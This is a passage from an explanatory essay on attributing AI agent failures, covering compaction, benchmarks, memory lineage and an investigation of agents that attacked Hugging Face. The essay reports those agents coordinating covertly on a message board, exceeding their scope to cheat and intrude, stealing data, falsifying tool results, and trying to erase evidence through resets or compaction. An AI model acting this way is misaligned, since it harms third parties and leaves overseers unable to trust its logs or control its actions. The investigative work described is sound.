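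*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) also starts from the final result and follows handoffs and repeated details such as numbers and identifiers. Its method would probably connect the `DROP` command to the sub-agent's report through the name `orders_2019`. It then places the connected steps together for a model to compare, which might make the change from "appears unused" to "safe to drop" easier to spot.

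CoLFA located more errors exactly than any of ten other methods in tests with two models on Who&When and on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. It beat the best of them by 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points but used 66% to 90% fewer tokens. For a company with thousands of failures to examine, saving tokens may matter more than the small gain in accuracy.

The highest scores come from a model trained specifically for attribution. On a different benchmark, TracerTraj, *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) identified the right agent in 81.0% of cases and the right step in 63.3%. The best existing method scored 75.2% and 52.7%, and reading the whole log at once scored 59.8% and 20.5%.

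ASCon's scores are about twice as high as those of the methods tested on Who&When, but they aren't directly comparable because the failures are different. Some of TracerTraj's labels come from faults that a program inserted into runs, and these may be easier to recognize than an agent's own mistakes. ASCon also links each step only to its neighbours in time, not to the earlier steps whose information it used, so it can point an investigator to a suspicious step, but she would still have to trace the premise herself.

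### Attribution after compaction

None of these failure-attribution benchmarks appears to include compacted histories or runs with missing sub-agent transcripts. TraceElephant's test without inputs comes closest, but it removes the inputs from every step. A real investigator is more likely to have a good record of most of the run and nothing from one sub-agent, or from the hour before a compaction. Nobody has measured how often current methods would identify the wrong step in that situation. A tool that must choose a step from the log could attribute the failure to the orchestrator only because the sub-agent's steps are missing.

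CompAct-Bench includes compacted histories, but it measures whether an agent can finish its task, not whether anyone can explain a failure. It uses 200 tasks that an agent had solved in three out of three attempts. For each task, it stops a successful run partway through, has one of 12 models compress the history to about a tenth of its length, and lets the agent continue from the summary. The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12. Compaction may not explain the whole drop, because the agent had no more actions available than in the original run, and an agent that solves a task three times can fail on the fourth attempt.

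The way an agent fails may help an investigator decide where to look first. The agent often repeated work until it ran out of actions when a summary omitted information or progress, and it was more likely to stop too early when a summary presented tentative evidence as settled. The deleted table fits the second pattern, since the orchestrator had no reason to repeat a search that seemed conclusive.

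Min and Chen's analysis of failed runs is the closest existing work to the full tracing procedure. They traced 29 of the runs back to an entry in the summary. Two independent rounds of annotation agreed on every run, which suggests that the procedure is repeatable when the record is complete.

Their breakdown also shows what an investigator might find. In 15 of the 29 runs, the entry changed the meaning of the user's task when restating it. In five it told the agent to deliver a result nobody had asked for, and in three it contradicted a tool output. In the other six, it carried forward one of the agent's earlier choices or treated a partial result as complete. The runs came from only ten scenarios, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. Min and Chen also knew which check each run had failed, whereas a company may notice only that its tax report is broken.

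Attribution tools can also lose details through summarizing, because a long log may not fit into their context. *DeFA* (2026) builds a graph of how an error spread and gives it to a model that picks the root cause. In its worked example, one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another compares the rankings incorrectly at step 16, and step 19 gives the wrong count. DeFA correctly picks step 16. But if a log is too long, the model receives the suspect steps in full and only summaries of the rest. If those summaries turned "appears unused" into "unused", the tool could miss the change it was looking for.

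### Tracing an action to a memory entry

Suppose the orchestrator in the example had also saved a note that said "Old orders tables are safe to drop." A month later, an agent in a new session reads the note and deletes `orders_2018`. The investigator has to trace the deletion to the note, and the note to a session whose transcript may no longer exist.

Memory systems give her little help with this. Wang and colleagues' survey compares seven and finds that all offer at least partial support for tracing how notes are written and retrieved, but none fully handles conflicts between notes or checks a note against the evidence for it. Some security tools do better because they track how information flows through an agent. They can establish how the agent used a note in the current run, but not how the note came to exist. For example, they might connect the deletion of `orders_2018` to the note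 without tracing the note back to the search of a single repository.

The survey also lists 25 benchmark entries and finds none that tests the complete chain from evidence to action. The two memory benchmarks among them test whether agents remember and use information, but not whether anyone can trace a memory to its source. The survey covers 71 works selected by following citations, so it may have missed relevant systems, and no second person independently checked its ratings.

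*MemLineage*, by Ouyang and Hou (2026), comes closer to what the investigator needs. It attaches a cryptographic record of origin to every memory entry and uses a language model to help record which earlier entries each one derives from. Before a sensitive action, the software follows these links and blocks the action if its justification traces back to an untrusted outside source.

Ouyang and Hou tested three defences against three kinds of attack that plant false memories, and only MemLineage stopped every attack. The main test examined the mechanism in a controlled setup and didn't measure how a live agent behaves. MemLineage probably wouldn't have blocked the deletion of `orders_2018`, because the company's own agent wrote the false note. It could still have shown the investigator which entries the note came from, if the model had identified them correctly.

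Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, try to measure a memory's influence directly. They split the agent's history into pieces C₁, C₂ and so on, such as a user message, a memory or a tool output. They add the pieces one at a time and calculate how likely the model would be to produce the action a that it actually took. The score of piece i is the change it causes:

gᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁)

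Each sentence in the highest-scoring pieces then gets two scores. *Drop* measures how much less likely the action becomes without the sentence, and *hold* measures how well the sentence alone supports the action.

In one test, a financial adviser agent told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. An earlier message, in which the user said an expensive laptop had saved money and brought in extra income, received the highest score. That message plausibly explains the recommendation, and a reader looking only for errors might have missed it because the agent didn't fail at anything.

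The researchers tested the method on eight runs they had constructed, all with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The method also needs the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text, which many commercial services don't provide. The company in the example might only be able to rerun its orchestrator repeatedly.

### When several premises would each have been enough

Testing one premise at a time can give a misleading answer. Suppose the investigator reruns the orchestrator 100 times in each of four conditions and gets these hypothetical results:

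| Context | Runs in which the agent drops the table |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90 |
| Without "safe to drop" | 88 |
| Without the January 2020 date | 87 |
| Without either | 10 |

Each premise is enough by itself, so the agent usually leaves the table alone only when both are missing. Removing just one makes almost no difference, and she might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. To avoid this mistake, she would have to test combinations of premises. Ten possible premises have 1,024 combinations, so in practice she can test only the groups that seem most plausible.

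Qian and colleagues' hold score helps with this because it measures whether a sentence is enough on its own. Their score for whole pieces can still mislead because it depends on the order of the history. Whichever came first, the date or the summary line, would get most of the credit.

Tracing a premise through the record also doesn't prove that it influenced the action. The full record can show that "safe to drop" passed from the first summary to the third and was in the context when the agent wrote the command. But the agent might have ignored that line and dropped the table because of its age. Wang and colleagues' survey makes the same point about sub-agents: a log can show that a sub-agent sent a message, but not that the outcome would have been different without it.

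Careful investigators may also draw different maps of the same run. They might disagree about whether a statement that was present but unnecessary counts as a cause, or about which triggered the command, the user's request or the to-do item. The survey therefore suggests several alternatives to scoring against a single correct map, such as accepting any map that fits the record or giving less weight to links that annotators dispute.

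For the same reason, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats blaming a failure on compaction as a judgment rather than a measurement. It recommends that a named person approve any such judgment before a team uses it to change how its agents compact their histories. But some repairs don't depend on knowing the cause. If the company requires a person to approve every `DROP` command, the finance department has a chance to object, regardless of whether the agent relied on the summary, the date or both.

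## The Hugging Face investigation as a test of reconstruction

In August 2026, three researchers published an attempt to trace agents' actions in a real incident to the reasons behind them. They had about 1,300 transcripts to search.

A month earlier, OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit particular flaws in software. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. They found that they could leave messages for each other on an internal server that supplied software packages, and about 1,200 of them did. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on its production servers and copied private data and code. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July,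 and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they could establish in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

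The researchers had unusually good material. The transcripts included the agents' raw reasoning, which OpenAI's customers normally get only in encrypted form. The researchers also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Because the board and the transcripts were separate records, the researchers could check each for gaps using the other.

### Matching messages to agents

To find out how complete the transcripts were, Wijk and colleagues randomly sampled 100 messages from the board, excluding files. For each message, an AI agent searched all the transcripts for the tool call that had posted it.

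| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the agent, but its transcript ended before it sent the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a container reset had removed that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for an unknown reason | 1 |
| Found an agent that had probably written a script that sent the message, but not when the script sent it | 1 |
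| Found no agent | 1 |

The rows add up to 101, perhaps because one message, sent by a background script after its agent's transcript ended, fits two of them.

The researchers concluded that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of it. Most transcripts were missing a small part. Both figures are rough because they rest on a sample of 100 messages. The researchers found the agent for 99 of them, which is compatible with a true share slightly below 95%, and the action for 93, which is compatible with a true share between about 86% and 97%.

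The test also measures only what agents posted. If an agent changed its plan during a missing part of its transcript and posted nothing, no message would reveal the gap.

Earlier in the inquiry, a less complete record misled the researchers. On their first two visits, they worked with at most 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these contained only about 30% of the agents' activity related to the attack. The researchers thought that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing on the board, was a phase of a joint project. On the third visit, they had about 1,200 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for the board's name, and they learned that "PHASEONE" was an agent's name. It usually referred to one of the board's main coordinators.

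To study influence, the researchers also needed to know who had read each message. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, go through the transcripts one context window at a time. For each window, it listed the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important ones it read and reacted to. The researchers then matched the two lists to connect writers with readers. The resulting database contained about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, more than were on the board, partly because it included messages that agents had tried and failed to post.

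The model also scored each reading from 1 to 5 by how much it changed what the agent did. This comes close to measuring whether an action depended on a message, but the score is a model's judgment from the transcript. The researchers couldn't rerun most of the agents without the message to check the score, because about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted.

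The researchers had to estimate the order of different agents' actions because each transcript had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. They based their estimates on moments when an agent happened to see the time, for instance in the output of a command. When they hid a known time and estimated it from the others, the median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The method was least reliable near the start and end of a transcript and where known times were sparse.

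### Container resets

Each agent ran its commands in a container, an isolated computing environment with its own files. Sometimes a container reset, which wiped the recent part of the agent's transcript and returned its memory to an earlier state, but the messages it had already posted stayed on the board. Both sampled messages from these lost periods came from the same agent. In its later reasoning, that agent mentioned seeing messages it had written but did not remember sending.

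Unlike compaction, a reset removes recent text instead of older text and puts nothing in its place. The effect on the record is similar, because an action remains after the agent has lost the reasoning behind it.

A reset leaves an investigator with less evidence about the lost period than compaction with a full archive does, because the transcript and the agent's memory both have a gap there. The period after the reset may be easier to reconstruct, because the transcript and the agent's memory go back to about the same point. The investigator is then less likely to assume that the agent still remembered something it had forgotten.

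The agents seem to have adapted by occasionally backing up their notes to the board, which served as persistent memory. Wijk and colleagues used a separate method to estimate that resets had removed 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. That fits the two messages in the sample, but outsiders can't check the estimate because OpenAI redacted parts of the method.

Some agents wanted to trigger a reset to remove evidence of cheating. The researchers found no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July. A successful attempt might have erased its own traces, so the researchers based their assessment partly on the agents' long history of failures.

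Wijk and colleagues describe transcripts that were often many millions of tokens long, and their searches covered several context windows per run. They don't discuss compaction or explain what determined which information an agent kept from one window to the next. If an agent read a warning on 9 July, a reader can't tell whether the warning was still in its context when it joined the attack two days later.

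OpenAI's technical report briefly mentions compaction, listing "abusing context compaction" among the methods models sometimes used to try to erase or alter their outputs or message logs. An investigator therefore can't assume that every loss in compaction is accidental. OpenAI doesn't report how often models used this method or what it removed.

### How a false premise spread

The investigators could trace one important mistake from its source to its consequences. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to produce correct answers to their tasks. They held back from relying on these answers because they had read the ExploitGym research paper and inferred that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers.

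About ten hours after the board began, the agent that had started it handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. In one message, the older agent claimed that the scorer was strict about how agents got their answers. The newer agent, called PHASEONE[big] in the report, became the coordinator whose name the researchers had misread. It sent hundreds of assignments, most of them meant to make a forbidden answer look legitimate. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same effort, because agents hoped to learn there how the scorer worked.

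After the handoff, the coordinator also relied on a check it hadn't observed, as it would with a sub-agent's report. In the researchers' paraphrase, it reasoned that it didn't need to inspect a certain piece of source code because its predecessor had already done so.

The coordinator's assignments spread further when agents that accepted them passed on parts of the work. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be from about 15% to 49%.

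But a chain of assignments doesn't necessarily show why each agent joined the attack. The coordinator was not one of the main organizers, and an agent could have taken work from it on 9 July and joined the attack on 11 July for another reason. The researchers had AI agents classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases, but a direct assignment or division of labour in only 25. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

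Sometimes the raw reasoning was explicit. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Investigators could not have learned from a log of its commands that it recognized the limit, or what reasons it gave for ignoring it.

The researchers could also identify the author of a message more reliably than the agents could. Any agent could post under any name, and on 13 July one posted as another by mistake. Some agents then began signing messages cryptographically, but the researchers found only 429 signed messages by the end of that day. With nearly complete transcripts, they could trace almost any message to its author, and they found that a name usually belonged to one agent. An agent deciding whether to follow an unsigned instruction had no comparable way to check who wrote it.

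### Using AI agents to read the transcripts

A person reading about 400 tokens a minute would need 42 hours to read a million tokens. Reading all 1,300 transcripts would have taken one person about 27 working years, even if each had been only that long. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large nested trees of sub-agents. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

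A finding could go through several rounds of selection before a person read it. The model first read a context window and listed the entries that seemed most relevant, each with an explanation and a rating. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, sometimes asked a sub-agent to read a full transcript, and reported its conclusions. These reports came to more than a thousand pages. The researchers spot-checked them against the transcripts, but often had to rely on the agents' judgment.

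The inquiry's conclusions therefore depended on reports from agents whose full work nobody had read, which was the same weakness it was investigating. The researchers list several errors. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared an early figure, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for falsified tool results missed some produced by the agent that had started the board.

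The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and had described the change as routine diagnostics. The model's analysis did not make clear that the change was malicious and the description deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. Both analysis agents played down the most important fact, though neither lied outright.

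Results could also depend on how a search defined its target. The researchers report that at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In earlier searches, which used looser criteria and included some other kinds of tampering with the scorer, the figure was around 50%.

GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice for the analysis because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. Wijk and colleagues found no specific case in which it lied to them but couldn't rule it out. Repeating the main searches with another company's model would have been a useful check, although different models can make the same mistakes.

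The investigators argue that they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI, and the size of the record supports this. Some of their results are easier to trust than others. If an analysis agent matches a message to a tool call, a person can open the call and compare the two. It is much harder to check a claim that most agents had a certain motive, or that no transcript contains a subtler deception.

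### What OpenAI's report adds

OpenAI published its report on the same day. It covers earlier events that the outside researchers barely examined, including the training of the research model. Agents had been leaving notes for each other on the package server during training runs since May. OpenAI replaced the server on 6 July, which removed the old notes, but agents started a new board two days later. These agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use.

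The habit may therefore have come from training rather than from anything the agents had just read. OpenAI thinks it began with training on an official collaboration tool and then spread to improvised channels. In its review of one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. An influence from training wouldn't appear as a statement in the agent's context, so an investigator could reconstruct every input and still not find it.

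OpenAI also compared results across many runs. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, which is strong evidence that impossible or very hard tasks drove agents there. Nobody could have found this pattern in a single transcript.

People can evidently lose an important finding between one report and the next as well. OpenAI's staff also had an early warning on 27 June, when responders to a security alert found that an ExploitGym run was using the server as an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that the run could continue. When the server failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board and its significance, according to OpenAI.

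The two reports seem to conflict on whether agents' tampering with tool results reached the records that reviewers read. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their dataset, in which agents had falsified some tool results. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Those logs may differ from the transcripts the researchers read, or OpenAI may be describing other attempts. Neither report establishes which explanation is right, and Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

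Tool results are normally the most reliable part of a transcript, so even small falsifications in them matter. If a surprising conclusion depends on a tool result, an investigator should compare that result with a record the agent couldn't change, such as the logs of the service the agent was using.

### Limits on the researchers' access

OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. Critics objected that an inquiry on these terms wasn't truly independent, because the company under investigation controlled part of the text and could refuse to invite the researchers back.

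Wijk and colleagues partly concede this. They write that they knew their conduct might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and took no payment apart from the computing credits.

The criticism is stronger on the scope of the inquiry than on the data. OpenAI shared more than a thousand transcripts, which it attested were unredacted, and invited the researchers back twice after they pointed out gaps. They got most of their transcripts on the last visit, along with a way to check how complete the set was.

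OpenAI allowed the researchers to publish only 30 of the more than 100 extracts of raw reasoning in their private report, which limits what everyone else can check. The researchers paraphrased others in curly brackets and marked the parts they weren't sure they had understood. Readers can at least tell an agent's words from the researchers' interpretation, which they can't do with a typical compaction summary.

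The researchers had the same difficulty once they left OpenAI's offices. They describe one agent that seemed to decide, under pressure from another, to go ahead with an experiment that would probably make it fail its own task. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear whether it had confirmed that the experiment took place. The researchers added the story to their report after leaving, when they could no longer open the transcript to check.
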